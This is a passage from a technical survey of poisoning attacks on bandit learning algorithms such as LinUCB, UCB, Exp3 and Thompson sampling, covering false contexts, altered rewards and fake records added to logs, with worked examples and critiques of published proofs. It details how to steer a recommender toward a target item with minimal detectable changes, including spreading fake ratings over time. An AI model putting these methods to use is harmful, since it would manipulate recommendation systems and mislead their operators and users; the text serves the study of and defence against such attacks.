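Theorem 1 extends to restrictions of this kind. Garcelon and colleagues do not state the extension, but it can be derived from the same proof. Suppose the allowed contexts form a closed convex cone K, a closed convex set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. The non-negative vectors are one example. The polar cone K° consists of all vectors w for which ⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in K. Let H + K° be the set of all sums of a point in H and a vector in K°. Then:

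The attack is feasible exactly when the target's ellipsoid contains a point outside H + K°.

Suppose first that every point θ in the target's ellipsoid can be written as h + w, with h in H and w in K°. For any allowed z, ⟨z, θ⟩ = ⟨z, h⟩ + ⟨z, w⟩ ≤ ⟨z, h⟩, so some rival has an index at least as high as the target's.

Now suppose that some θ in the target's ellipsoid lies outside H + K°. This set is closed and convex, so it has a point nearest to θ. Let v be the vector from that point to θ. Then v has a larger inner product with θ than with any point in the set, including every point in H. If ⟨v, w⟩ were positive for some w in K°, adding a large enough multiple of w to a point in H would give a point in H + K° whose inner product with v exceeds ⟨v, θ⟩, which is a contradiction. So ⟨v, w⟩ ≤ 0 for every w in K°. By the bipolar theorem, the vectors with this property are exactly the members of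 K, so the attacker is allowed to show v.

If every context is allowed, K° contains only the zero vector and the condition reduces to Theorem 1. If features must be non-negative, K° contains the vectors with no positive entries. The target can then win only if it has a plausible parameter vector that no weighted average of the rivals' plausible vectors equals or exceeds in every feature. In the example, the average of the rivals' centres is (0.5, 0.5), which exceeds the target's centre in both features, so the target can win only if its disc is wide.

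A limit on the length of the context can also be derived. Let g be the largest lead that the target has over its strongest rival at any allowed context of length 1. If g is positive and contexts can have length at most L, the largest possible lead is L·g. The attack is therefore feasible exactly when

L·g ≥ ξ.

When all directions are allowed, g is the farthest that the target's ellipsoid extends beyond H. With r = 0.1 in the example, g is 0.0414, so if L = 1 the attacker can achieve a margin of 0.04 but not 0.05. An attacker who only needs to avoid a tie can make the margin ξ tiny, and the length limit then has almost no effect. A larger margin is useful if the attacker's copy of the algorithm's estimates is slightly out of date.

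Length matters more if the context includes a feature that always equals 1, which many linear models use to give each arm a baseline reward. The attacker then can't scale the whole context. Grivas and colleagues describe a corresponding effect in classifiers, where this constant is called a bias term. Limiting inputs to a range around the origin doesn't change which classes can win unless there is a bias term, in which case some classes win only when the inputs are large enough. For example, ignoring exploration bonuses, suppose a rival's reward is always 1 and the target's reward is w, the only other feature. The target wins only if w is greater than 1, so a website that accepts only values of w between 0 and 1 is safe from this attack.

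Some attackers can change the context only by a limited amount. In *Learning to Attack*, each arm has its own feature vector, and the attacker cannot change any entry by more than ε in a round. The largest entry change for each arm, summed over all arms and rounds, must also stay within a budget B. Under such limits, the user's true context affects both how large a change the attacker needs and whether that change is allowed.

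In the disc example with non-negative features and r = 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.341, the target wins whenever the smaller feature is more than about 0.845 times the larger. For a user with context (1, 0.5), the attacker must change the context to about (0.81, 0.69), a shift of about 0.187 in each feature. With ε = 0.1, the attack on this user is infeasible, although it would work on a user whose features were already nearly equal. For an attacker limited to small changes, the hull and cone conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

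### The size of the confidence sets

Uncertainty about the target helps the attacker because a larger ellipsoid is more likely to extend beyond the hull. Uncertainty about the rivals hinders the attacker because it enlarges the hull. In the disc example, where the rivals' discs have radius ρ, the target's radius must exceed ρ − 0.141 when any context is allowed and ρ + 0.141 when features must be non-negative.

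| Radius of the rivals' discs | Target radius needed, any context | Target radius needed, non-negative features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (a single point is enough) | above 0.141 |
| 0.1 | none (a single point is enough) | above 0.241 |
| 0.2 | above 0.059 | above 0.341 |
| 0.4 | above 0.259 | above 0.541 |

To convert these radii to numbers of pulls, suppose that λ = 1, that β stays at 1 (in reality it grows slowly), and that each arm's past contexts were split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1). After n pulls, an arm's disc has radius 1/√(1 + n/2), so a radius of 0.2 corresponds to 48 pulls. If each rival has 48 pulls and the centres are as before, an attacker who can show any context can promote the target as long as the target has no more than 580 pulls. If features must be non-negative, the limit is 15 pulls. A newly added arm is therefore easier to promote than one with a long record.

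At the start of a run, however, no target is feasible. LinUCB starts with the same estimate and matrix V for every arm, so all the ellipsoids are identical and no context gives any arm a higher upper confidence bound than the others. An attack becomes possible when the algorithm has learned about the other arms but not yet about the target.

Making LinUCB more cautious by increasing β for all arms may help or hurt the attacker. Suppose the increase multiplies every radius in the example by k. If the target starts with r = 0.1 and any context is allowed, its largest lead at unit length is 0.1414 − 0.1k, so the attack becomes infeasible once k reaches √2. If the target starts with r = 0.3 and features must be non-negative, its largest lead is 0.1k − 0.1414, so the attack becomes feasible once k exceeds √2. The results differ because larger discs grow by more, which favours the rivals in the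 first case and the target in the second.

If every arm gets plenty of varied data, the ellipsoids shrink almost to points and feasibility depends on the positions of the parameter vectors. With d features and at most d + 1 arms, no vector lies in the convex hull of the others unless they line up in a special way. Three points in the plane, for instance, normally form a triangle, so none lies on the segment between the other two. An attacker who can show any context can then promote any arm, including arms that are never the best choice for an honest user, such as the target in the disc example when features are non-negative.

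With more arms than this, some vectors may lie inside the hull of the others, but Grivas and colleagues' results suggest that this is rare when there are hundreds of features. They examined 7 language models and 143 translation models. Such models typically have tens of thousands of words or word fragments and between 256 and 1,024 features. Only 13 of the translation models had any words that could never be the most probable, and those words were mostly rare or noisy vocabulary entries. However, a recommender system's parameters may differ from the trained output layers of these models.

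Garcelon and colleagues report higher figures for their own data, where 5% of the joke vectors in the Jester data set, 8% of the film vectors in MovieLens and 20% of the vectors in their synthetic data lay inside the hull of the others. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which describes the synthetic data as 10 arms with 30 features. With ten random vectors in 30 dimensions, one almost never lies inside the hull of the rest, so the researchers may have used a different setup for this experiment.

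### Checking the condition

For any given z, the attacker can check whether the target wins by computing each arm's index. Checking whether a given point of the target's ellipsoid lies in the hull is also quick, because the problem is convex. Deciding whether any point of the ellipsoid lies outside the hull is much harder. *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems* (Freund and Orlin, 1985) proves that deciding whether a ball extends beyond the convex hull of a given list of points is NP-complete. Theorem 1 leads to this problem in the limiting case where the target's ellipsoid is a ball and the rivals' ellipsoids have shrunk to points.

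Anyone can verify that a given context makes the target arm win, but with many features, failing to find such a context doesn't prove that the site is safe. Garcelon and colleagues also describe a quicker search that tests only the centre of the target's ellipsoid, so it misses some feasible attacks.

### How often the condition holds during a run

If the target is the best arm for some honest users, the condition must hold in most rounds of a run without attacks. Suppose that a fraction μ of visitors have contexts for which the target is better than every other arm by at least Δ. In a round where the condition fails, no context gives the target the highest index on its own. LinUCB therefore picks a different arm for these visitors too (ignoring ties), at a cost of at least Δ in expected reward. If m is the expected number of such rounds in a run of length T, then

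regret ≥ μ · m · Δ.

LinUCB's regret is at most of order √T, leaving logarithmic factors aside, so m is at most of order √T/(μΔ). (In the appendix, Garcelon and colleagues define the gap using the largest difference between the target and another arm. It should be the smallest, because LinUCB may pick the second-best arm.)

The share of rounds in which the condition fails therefore tends to zero, though possibly slowly. If μ and Δ are both 0.1 and regret is exactly √T, the bound allows up to 100,000 failures in a million rounds.

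This guarantee applies only to runs without attacks. The regret bound relies on each ellipsoid containing the true parameter with high probability, which requires the algorithm to pair each reward with the context that produced it. Under attack, LinUCB pairs the reward from x with the false context z. Theorem 1 still determines which attacks are feasible in each round, given the current ellipsoids, but there is no longer any guarantee of how often its condition will hold.

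False pairs may make later attacks easier. In the disc example with r = 0.1 and β = 1, suppose the target's true parameter is (0.4, 0.4) and rewards have no noise. A user with context (1, 1) visits, and the attacker shows LinUCB the context (−1, −1). LinUCB pulls the target, predicting a reward of −0.8, but receives 0.8. It therefore moves its estimate of the target's parameter to about (0.384, 0.384), further from the rivals. The target's ellipsoid now extends 0.063 beyond the hull, up from 0.041. After five such visits, the ellipsoid no longer contains the true parameter.

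They may also make later attacks impossible. Suppose that features must be non-negative and r = 0.36, so that the attack is only just feasible. A user with context (1, 0.5) visits, and the attacker shows LinUCB (1, 1) instead. LinUCB predicts a reward of 0.8 for the target and receives 0.6. It lowers the target's estimate, and the extra record shrinks the target's ellipsoid along the diagonal. The target now falls short of the rivals by 0.050 even in its best direction, so the attacker can't repeat the attack until the rivals' ellipsoids have shrunk too.

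## Steering the learner by altering rewards as they arrive

A false context can fail because the rivals' confidence ellipsoids may leave no direction in which the target looks best. An attacker who alters rewards as they arrive can always make the target look best, provided that rewards can take any value and each arm has its own estimate. (When arms share a parameter, some environments resist this attack.) Against UCB, the total change to the rewards needed to keep the target looking best for a whole run can grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

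### When the attacker knows the gaps

In Jun and colleagues' oracle attack, the attacker uses the arms' true mean rewards to keep every other arm's apparent mean at least a margin ε below the target arm's. An algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows as log T then pulls the other arms only about log T times. The attacker alters rewards only in those rounds, so the total amount of alteration also grows as log T.

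Arms A and B again have true means of 0.6 and 0.4, with σ = 0.1, and the attacker's target is B. With ε = 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.3 from every reward for A, so A's mean appears to be 0.3. UCB's regret bound limits the expected number of pulls of A to about 515 in a million rounds, so the expected total change to the rewards is at most about 155. The algorithm's owner loses 0.2 in nearly every round, or almost 200,000 in total.

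An attacker who doesn't know the gaps could guess a constant and subtract it from every rival reward. Jun and colleagues show that this works only if the constant exceeds the largest gap. If the attacker subtracts only 0.1 in the example, A's mean appears to be 0.5, which is still higher than B's 0.4. UCB keeps pulling A in almost every round, so the attacker reduces rewards by a total of about 100,000 over the million rounds without getting UCB to switch to B. In Jun and colleagues' simulations with a gap of 1, subtracting 1.2 worked but subtracting 0.8 did not.

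A high guess avoids this failure but makes the attacker alter rewards more than necessary for every rival with a small gap. Liu and Shroff let the attacker choose a separate constant for each rival, but each constant must exceed that rival's gap, which the attacker doesn't know either.

### Why the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone

The attacker could instead raise the target's rewards, but this would take a much larger total change than lowering the rivals' rewards. Shifting the average of N rewards requires changing their total by N times the shift, and in a successful attack the target has almost T pulls while each rival has very few. Keeping B's average 0.2 higher for a million rounds would require adding a total of about 200,000 to its rewards. Raising a few early rewards by a lot wouldn't help, because later unaltered rewards would dilute the effect.

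This is the opposite of the advice for an attacker who changes a stored log to flip one decision. In that case, the target had only 20 of the 100 records, so raising its rewards required a smaller change.

### The attack on UCB

Jun and colleagues' attack replaces the unknown means with averages of the rewards the attacker has seen. It needs a margin of error for those averages:

β(N) = σ√((2/N) · log(π²KN²/3δ)),

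where K is the number of arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of every arm's true rewards stays within β(N) of its mean throughout the run, where N is the arm's current number of pulls.

The attacker lets the initial pull of each arm go through unaltered and never changes a reward for the target. When UCB pulls rival i after that, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that brings the rival's average, including the new reward, down to

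μ̂ₖ − 2β(Nₖ) − Δ₀.

If the average is already that low, the attacker does nothing. The attacker chooses the margin Δ₀ > 0 in advance.

The term 2β(Nₖ) allows for sampling error in the target's average reward. The current average may be too high by up to β(Nₖ), and a later one may be too low by up to the same amount, so subtracting 2β(Nₖ) from the current average gives a lower bound on every later average. The rival's average therefore stays at least Δ₀ below the target's until UCB next pulls that rival.

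This limits how often UCB can return. Suppose it pulls rival i in round t, when the rival already has Nᵢ pulls and the attacker has dealt with the latest of them. The rival's index must be at least as high as the target's, so its bonus alone has to make up the margin:

3σ√(log t / Nᵢ) > Δ₀, and therefore Nᵢ < 9σ² log t / Δ₀².

The new pull adds one to the count. Allowing for the unaltered first pull, Jun and colleagues obtain a limit of

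2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀²

pulls per rival. For a million rounds this is about 126 if Δ₀ = σ, and 11 if Δ₀ = σ√(log T).

The cost follows from the same rule as before, that the total subtracted from an arm's rewards is its number of pulls times the shift in its average. The attacker has to cover the gap, the margin and the errors in the estimates, so the total for rival i is at most

Nᵢ · (Gᵢ + Δ₀ + 4β(Nᵢ)).

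With Δ₀ = σ, both Nᵢ and the total change to the rewards are of order log T. An attacker who knows T can reduce that total by setting Δ₀ to σ√(log T). Each rival then gets at most 11 pulls however long the run is, and the total change is of order KΔ₀ = Kσ√(log T), plus a term for the gaps that doesn't grow with T.

Jun and colleagues' conclusion that an attack designed for UCB can beat the oracle holds when the oracle's ε is fixed. But their appendix shows that an oracle that knows T and lets ε grow as √(log T) can attack UCB with a total change to the rewards of the same order as the UCB-specific attack.

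### A small total with a large early change

In Jun and colleagues' two-arm simulation, UCB pulled the target arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack. Without the attack, it pulled the target 156 times. The attacker doesn't alter the reward from the first pull of each arm, so a run with only two pulls of the other arm contains at most one altered reward.

In the example with A and B, suppose that there is no noise, although UCB and the attacker both still allow for σ = 0.1, and that δ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = σ√(log T) ≈ 0.372. UCB tries each arm once and then pulls A, which has the higher average. Since β(1) is about 0.312, the attacker has to bring A's average down to 0.4 − 2β(1) − Δ₀ ≈ −0.597. The first reward of 0.6 has already been recorded, so the attacker changes the second to −1.79. A's bonus would take almost four billion rounds to make up the difference, so the attacker doesn't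 need to change any more rewards in a run of a million rounds.

With Δ₀ = σ, the first change is smaller and UCB returns to A around round 129,000. By then the attacker has a precise estimate of the target's mean and holds A's average only about 0.1 below that estimate. UCB pulls A about 90 times in quick succession before A's bonus drops below that margin.

| Margin Δ₀ | Limit on pulls of A | Limit on total cost | Pulls of A without noise | Total cost without noise | Largest single change |
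|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 126 | 62 | about 118 | about 36 | 1.85 |
| σ√(log T) ≈ 0.372 | 11 | 12 | 2 | 2.39 | 2.39 |

An attack in this literature therefore counts as "small" if its total change to the rewards is small compared with the length of the run, even if it changes a single reward by a very large amount. The reported −1.79 is almost 24 noise standard deviations below A's true mean, and even a crude outlier check would flag it. In Jun and colleagues' plots, the total change also jumps sharply near the start and then grows slowly. Their analysis puts no upper limit on a single change, and they note that bounded or discrete rewards, such as star ratings, would need a different analysis.

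### Without knowing the length of the run

A fixed margin is a problem when T is unknown because the log t factor in the bonus eventually overcomes it, after which UCB repeatedly returns to the rival. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could still keep the total change to the rewards below log T.

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed that this is possible if the margin grows with each return. After a rival's n-th pull, the attacker holds its average below the target's by 2β(Nₖ) plus 3σ · 1.1ⁿ. UCB can pull the rival again only if

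3σ√(log t / n) ≥ 3σ · 1.1ⁿ.

Each return makes the next margin 10% larger, so log t has to grow by at least 21% before the bonus can overcome it. If the earliest UCB could return is round t, the following return can't come before round t^1.21. The number of pulls therefore grows only as log log T. Zuo's bound is 14 pulls per rival in a million rounds and 18 in a trillion. The proof drops the factor 1/√n from the bonus, and keeping it lowers the first figure to 6. At every point in the run, the total change to the rewards is of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the gaps, ignoring factors of log log T.

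No attack on UCB can do much better. Suppose that UCB is still pulling the target late in the run, in round t, and that the rival has N pulls by then. To keep the rival's index below the target's, the attacker must have offset both the gap G and the rival's bonus. Shifting an average of N rewards that far costs about

N · (G + 3σ√(log t / N)) = NG + 3σ√(N log t),

less an allowance for noise. This is smallest when N = 1, and it is still of order G + σ√(log T). An attacker who changes only a handful of rewards must therefore make at least one large change, and that change must be larger in longer runs.

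Attacking the ε-greedy algorithm takes a larger total change to the rewards, because some of its pulls are random. If its exploration rate falls as 1/t, it pulls each rival about log T times regardless of the rewards, and the attacker has to offset the gap each time. Zuo proves a lower bound of order G log T, which matches the growth rate of Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy. UCB's systematic exploration makes it easier to attack, since a single very bad reward can postpone further exploration of an arm almost indefinitely. The published version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024), adds an attack of order √(log T) on Thompson sampling, matching lower bounds, and a defence.

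### Attacks that don't depend on the algorithm

The attacks above rely on knowing UCB's formula. Liu and Shroff's adaptive attack by constant estimation (ACE) does without it. ACE is the oracle attack with an estimated gap. When the algorithm pulls rival i, the attacker subtracts

μ̂ᵢ − μ̂ₖ + β(Nᵢ) + β(Nₖ),

or nothing if this is negative. Both averages come from the true rewards, so with high probability the expression exceeds the true gap in every round. Liu and Shroff conclude that any algorithm with logarithmic regret will settle on the target, at a cost of order log T.

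Garcelon and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. An ordinary regret guarantee assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Under ACE the distribution drifts, because the amount subtracted changes as the estimates improve, so the guarantee might not apply.

For UCB, a rough calculation suggests that the gap matters. The n-th altered reward for a rival has a mean only about β(n) below the target's, and β(n) shrinks towards zero. After a large number N of pulls, the rival's average is about 4σ√(log N / N) below the target's, while its bonus is 3σ√(log t / N). UCB keeps returning to the rival until the shortfall in its average exceeds the bonus, which happens when N reaches roughly t^(9/16). The number of rival pulls and the attack cost therefore grow slightly faster than √T. This growth is still sublinear, so the attack works, but the cost is well above the logarithmic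 cost in the theorem.

Liu and Shroff's simulations support this. Over 100,000 rounds with two arms, ACE changed the rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy, but by much more than their attack on UCB.

### Contextual ACE

Garcelon and colleagues adapted ACE to contextual bandits with a separate parameter for each arm. In one version, the attacker replaces every reward from a rival arm with mean-zero noise, whatever the context. The true expected rewards are assumed to be positive, so the target becomes the best arm for every user. The noise always has the same distribution, so the altered rewards don't drift and the guarantee of any no-regret algorithm still holds. The attack succeeds with a sublinear total change to the rewards, as long as the target's expected reward stays above some fixed positive value. For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues' bound on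 the number of rival pulls grows as the square of log T.

Replacing every rival reward can change the rewards more than necessary. In the other version, the attacker uses confidence ellipsoids built from the true rewards and subtracts only enough to bring the rival's expected reward down to 1 − γ times a lower bound on the target's. It never changes a reward by more than 1. The altered rewards drift again, and Garcelon and colleagues have no proof that this version works against every stochastic algorithm. Unlike ACE, it keeps a lasting margin, set by γ. When they moved γ towards zero in simulations, the number of target pulls fell sharply.

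The experiments tested both versions on synthetic data, joke ratings (Jester) and film ratings (MovieLens), with 40 random problems per data set and a million rounds per problem. The algorithms under attack were LinUCB, ε-greedy, a linear version of Thompson sampling, and Exp4, which learns which of several expert advisers to follow. The table gives the average share of rounds in which each algorithm pulled the target.

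| Algorithm | Attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | None | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| | Drifting | 99.6% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| | Stationary | 99.6% | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| ε-greedy | None | 11.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| | Drifting | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| | Stationary | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | None | 9.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| | Drifting | 99.9% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
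| | Stationary | 97.8% | 78.5% | 84.6% |
| Exp4 | None | 9.4% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| | Drifting | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| | Stationary | 99.4% | 98.8% | 93.4% |

The drifting version did at least as well as the stationary one in almost every case, although a million rounds can't show what happens in the limit. Only the stationary version has the general guarantee, and its 78.5% on Jester shows how slowly a guarantee of "all but a sublinear number of rounds" can take effect.

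An appendix to the same paper describes a much cruder attack on a LinUCB system that updates in batches. The attacker rewrites (K − 1) · d records in one batch, including their contexts and arm labels, which comes to 270 records with 10 arms and 30 features. The false records show each rival arm earning zero reward for very large contexts in each of the d feature directions, so LinUCB estimates the rivals' rewards as near zero with very little uncertainty. Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, LinUCB then pulls the target arm in every later round. But the false contexts have lengths of order √T, far above the limit L on genuine contexts, so a simple check on context length would reject them.

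### Learners built for changing rewards

Algorithms designed for the adversarial bandit problem have regret guarantees that don't assume fixed distributions. The problem is usually stated with losses between 0 and 1 in place of rewards. The best-known algorithm, Exp3, picks arms at random, giving less weight to arms with high estimated losses. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) show that falsified feedback can still steer such algorithms, using the regret guarantee itself.

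Their attacker knows only the rate α at which the algorithm's regret grows, where regret is at most M · T^α for some constant M. For Exp3, α is 1/2. Suppose first that the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum. The attacker reports a loss of 1 whenever the algorithm pulls a rival, and leaves the target's losses alone. The algorithm behaves as if these were the true losses, and its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, including ones that drift. Each rival pull now adds at least ρ to the regret, so the expected number of such pulls is at most M · T^α/ρ. The same bound applies to the expected total change to the losses, because no single change exceeds 1. An algorithm with a better regret guarantee can therefore be attacked with a smaller total change.

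If the target's own loss is sometimes 1, raising the rivals' losses to 1 only produces a tie. The attacker then has to lower the target's reported losses as well, and lowering them by a constant amount each round would make the total change grow linearly with T. Ma and Zhou let the reduction shrink over time, so that the target's reported loss in round t is at most 1 − t^(−s). Each rival pull then adds at least T^(−s) to the regret, so the learner can make at most about T^(α+s) of them, while the changes to the target's losses add up to about T^(1−s). These two quantities are equal at s = (1 − α)/2, where the total change is of order T^((1+α)/2). For Exp3 this is T^(3/4), compared with √T in the easier case.

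Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that works on every algorithm with regret of order T^α must, on some of them, change the losses by a total of at least order T^α. Their proof uses a version of Exp3 with a learning rate η of order T^(−α). This algorithm pulls a rival arm whose true loss is always zero in at least T/K rounds, unless the losses it observes from that arm add up to about 1/η. The attacker has to add all of that loss, which is of order T^α. This lower bound matches the total change the attack makes in the easier case, but the gap between T^α and T^((1+α)/2) remains open in general.

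In simulations with two arms and a million rounds, the non-target arm's true loss was always 0. When the target's true loss was always 0.5, the attack made Exp3 pull the target in 98.5% of rounds, up from 1.5%, by changing the losses by an average of about 0.015 per round. When the target's true loss was always 1, Exp3 pulled it in 92.4% of rounds, up from 0.8%, and the average change was 0.11 per round. These averages are far higher than for the attacks on UCB, partly because every altered loss has to stay within the valid range and partly because Exp3 never stops exploring at random.

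Low regret doesn't rule out this kind of steering. If the target always loses 1 and its rival always loses 1 − 1/√T, an algorithm that pulls the target in every round has a regret of only √T, which is within Exp3's guarantee. Ma and Zhou therefore also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 designed to keep regret low against an attacker with a known total budget. With the target's loss at 0.5 and an assumed budget of √T, ExpRb pulled the target in 98.3% of rounds. With an assumed budget of T^0.9, that share fell to 63.2% and the attacker's average change to the losses rose to 0.37 per round, but ExpRb's guarantee is then much weaker than Exp3's.

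## Steering the learner with fake but valid feedback

In the previous section's example, the attacker reported a reward of −1.79 for an arm that pays 0.6. No site that collects star ratings or clicks would accept such a value. Jun and colleagues' attack also requires the attacker to rewrite genuine feedback, which on most sites only the operator can do. Later work first removes the need for out-of-range rewards, then the need to rewrite feedback.

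### Valid rewards without seeing the choice

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, keep every altered reward between 0 and 1. Their attacker also has to alter the rewards before the algorithm chooses an arm, and never sees which arm it chose. The attack has three phases:

1. For C₁ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0.
2. For C₂ rounds, the attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and every other reward to 0.
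3. The attacker stops and leaves all later rewards alone.

The first phase makes all arms look equally bad, so the algorithm keeps trying each of them and collects many zero rewards for the rivals. In the previous section's attacks, by contrast, the algorithm rarely pulls the rivals, so the attacker gets few chances to lower their averages.

The version of UCB in this paper gives an arm pulled N times a bonus of √(log T / N), where T is the full horizon. A rival arm that has returned only zeros has an index equal to this bonus, which stays below the target's mean μ once N exceeds log T / μ². With K arms, the first phase therefore has to last about K log T / μ² rounds. Xu and colleagues prove that a total of this order is enough to make UCB pull the target in all but O(K log T / μ²) rounds, with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

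They tested the attack on two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8, with the second as the target and T = 50,000. Since log T / μ² is 16.9, each arm needs 17 zeros, which matches their choice of C₁ = 34. They set C₂ to 66. If all 66 of those rounds go to the target, its average rises to 66/83 ≈ 0.795, close to its true mean, and genuine rewards then keep it there. The better arm's index stays at about 0.798, slightly below the target's average plus its bonus. After the 100 altered rounds, 0.2% of the run, UCB almost never pulled the better arm.

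If the attacker doesn't know μ, it extends the first phase until it has a good enough estimate of it. The paper's stopping rule uses the number of times the algorithm has pulled the target, which this attacker can't see. But the attacker sees every arm's true reward in each round before changing it, so it can count rounds instead.

The attack exploits a weakness of all "mean-based" algorithms, including UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. These algorithms choose arms using only their average rewards and pull counts. (The full definition also requires that a higher average never makes an arm less likely to be chosen, and that more pulls never make an apparently inferior arm more likely to be chosen.) They treat the error in an average as sampling noise that shrinks with more pulls, so they don't account for bias that an attacker added early on. Xu and colleagues prove that for every mean-based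 algorithm with sublinear regret on honest data, there is an environment in which altering a sublinear number of rounds makes its regret linear.

Exp3 isn't mean-based, and Xu and colleagues point out that it resists this attacker. Its regret on the altered rewards is of order √T whatever those rewards are. Altering C rounds changes any arm's total by at most C, so the regret on the true rewards is at most of order √T + 2C, which is sublinear in T if C is. Ma and Zhou's successful attack on Exp3 is consistent with this bound because their attacker sees each choice, and only changes to the chosen arm's loss count toward the attack's total, whereas Xu and colleagues count a round as corrupted if the attacker changes any arm's reward, chosen or not.

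### How long a suppressed arm stays unpulled

The observation-free attacker still overwrites the feedback of the first 100 genuine visitors. In the model of Zeng and colleagues (2025), the attacker can only add records, which the algorithm handles like real ones. The attack rests on a lemma about how long UCB stays away from a rival after its average has fallen. With β as the margin of error from Jun and colleagues' attack and δ₀ > 0 as a number the attacker chooses, the lemma is:

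If rival arm i has N recorded rewards averaging at most μ̂ₖ − 2β(Nₖ) − 3σδ₀, UCB will not pull it before round exp(Nδ₀²).

The rival's bonus, 3σ√(log t / N), is smaller than 3σδ₀ as long as log t < Nδ₀². While this holds, the bonus can't make up the last part of the rival's deficit. The term 2β(Nₖ) has the same role as in Jun and colleagues' attack. The lemma holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

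The waiting time grows exponentially with the number of records. With δ₀ = 1, seven records keep UCB from pulling the rival until about round 1,100, and fourteen until about round 1.2 million. The attacker therefore waits until the rival has log T / δ₀² records, rounded up, and then lowers the rival's average to the required level ℓ = μ̂ₖ − 2β(Nₖ) − 3σδ₀. UCB won't pull the rival again before the run ends.

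If fake rewards could take any value, one record per rival would be enough. With valid rewards, the attacker adds a batch of records with the lowest possible reward, r_min. Setting the new average equal to ℓ gives

number of fake records = N · (μ̂ᵢ − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min).

Take arms A and B again, with means of 0.6 and 0.4, σ = 0.1, a million rounds and B as the target. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose for now that there is no noise and the attacker knows B's mean, so the 2β term drops out. With δ₀ = 1, the attacker waits until A has 14 records and then has to bring its average down to 0.1. A single fake reward would have to be −6.9, which is outside the valid range, so the attacker instead adds 14 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 70 fake rewards of 0.

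The 70 zeros are more than necessary, because the lemma's trigger doesn't account for how they also raise A's count to 84 and shrink its bonus. If the attacker adds ten zeros right after A's first pull, A's average is 0.055 and its bonus never exceeds 0.336 in a million rounds, so its index stays below 0.4.

An attacker who has to estimate B's mean needs far more records. By the time UCB has pulled A about 400 times, it has pulled B only about ten times, and the margin 2β is still about 0.28 (for δ = 0.05), which is most of the distance between B's average and zero. By a rough calculation, the guaranteed version of the attack takes more than 3,000 zeros, whatever δ₀ the attacker chooses.

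The formula fails if ℓ is at or below r_min, because adding rewards of r_min can't bring an average below r_min. Zeng and colleagues therefore assume that the target's mean exceeds r_min by at least 3β(1) + 3σδ₀, or in practice that ℓ is above r_min when the attacker acts. Under this assumption, the number of fake records per rival is of order log T for a fixed δ₀. In one version of the paper, they also claim that this number falls to order √(log T) if δ₀ grows like √(log T). That can't be right for bounded rewards, since 3σδ₀ would eventually exceed the reward range.

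### Spreading the records over time

Seventy zero ratings added at once to an item with 14 reviews would look suspicious. Zeng and colleagues therefore also consider a site where an attacker can add at most f fake records at a time and must wait a minimum time between batches for the same arm. Their periodic attack adds one batch, uses the lemma's reasoning to work out how long UCB will go without choosing the rival, and adds the next batch before that time ends.

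When B's mean is known, a batch of 20 zeros lowers A's average from 0.6 to 0.247. UCB then doesn't choose A until about round 6,900, and a second batch before then prevents it from choosing A for the rest of the run. If the site's minimum delay is longer than the calculated wait, UCB may choose A between batches and collect genuine rewards, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A small first batch may not suppress the rival at all. Five zeros lower A's average only to 0.442, still above B's 0.4. The paper's formula for the waiting time squares the difference between the two arms' averages (adjusted for the error margin), so it can give a long wait even when the rival is still ahead. The attacker has to check the sign of the difference first.

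Zeng and colleagues tested both schedules on MovieLens film ratings with ten arms, 100,000 rounds and batches of up to five. Under both, UCB chose the target arm in nearly every round after some early exploration. The total distance between the fake rewards and the arms' true means was about the same under the periodic schedule as under the single batch, or smaller.

They also attacked Thompson sampling on ten simulated arms with means from 0.45 to 0.9, with the worst arm as the target. In runs of a million rounds, an average of 17.65 fake records per run raised the target's share of pulls to 99.99%. With a simpler heuristic that used a matched number of fake records, the share was 0.01%. The noise was very low (σ = 0.05), so an arm's average was accurate after a few pulls. Clicks are much noisier, so an attack on a system that learns from them would need more records.

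### Poisoning the history before deployment

In Zeng and colleagues (2026), the attacker can add fake records only before deployment, to the log that the site uses to start its algorithm. The attack succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB pulls the target in every round after deployment. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the number of fake records.

In this setting the attacker may have to praise the target as well as criticize its rivals. Keeping the target's average above its true mean for a whole online run takes a total change that grows linearly with T, so most online attacks do not change the target's rewards. But praise is common in real manipulation. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in return for five-star reviews. A good review of the target also improves its position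 against every competitor, not just one as a bad review of a competitor would.

The attacker needs to add fake high rewards for the target when the target's true mean is close to r_min. A rival's average can't fall below r_min and its bonus is always positive, so its index is always above r_min. Without fake rewards, the target's average falls towards r_min as genuine feedback arrives. The attacker therefore needs to add enough of them to keep the target's average above r_min until the end of the run.

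Let R be the reward range, r_max − r_min, and let ρ be how far above r_min the attacker wants to keep the target's average. Suppose the target's true mean is r_min, and the log has very few genuine records. By the end of the run, the target has about T genuine records with an average of r_min. Adding n records with the highest reward raises its average by nR/(T + n). This increase equals ρ when n = Tρ/(R − ρ), which is approximately Tρ/R when ρ is small.

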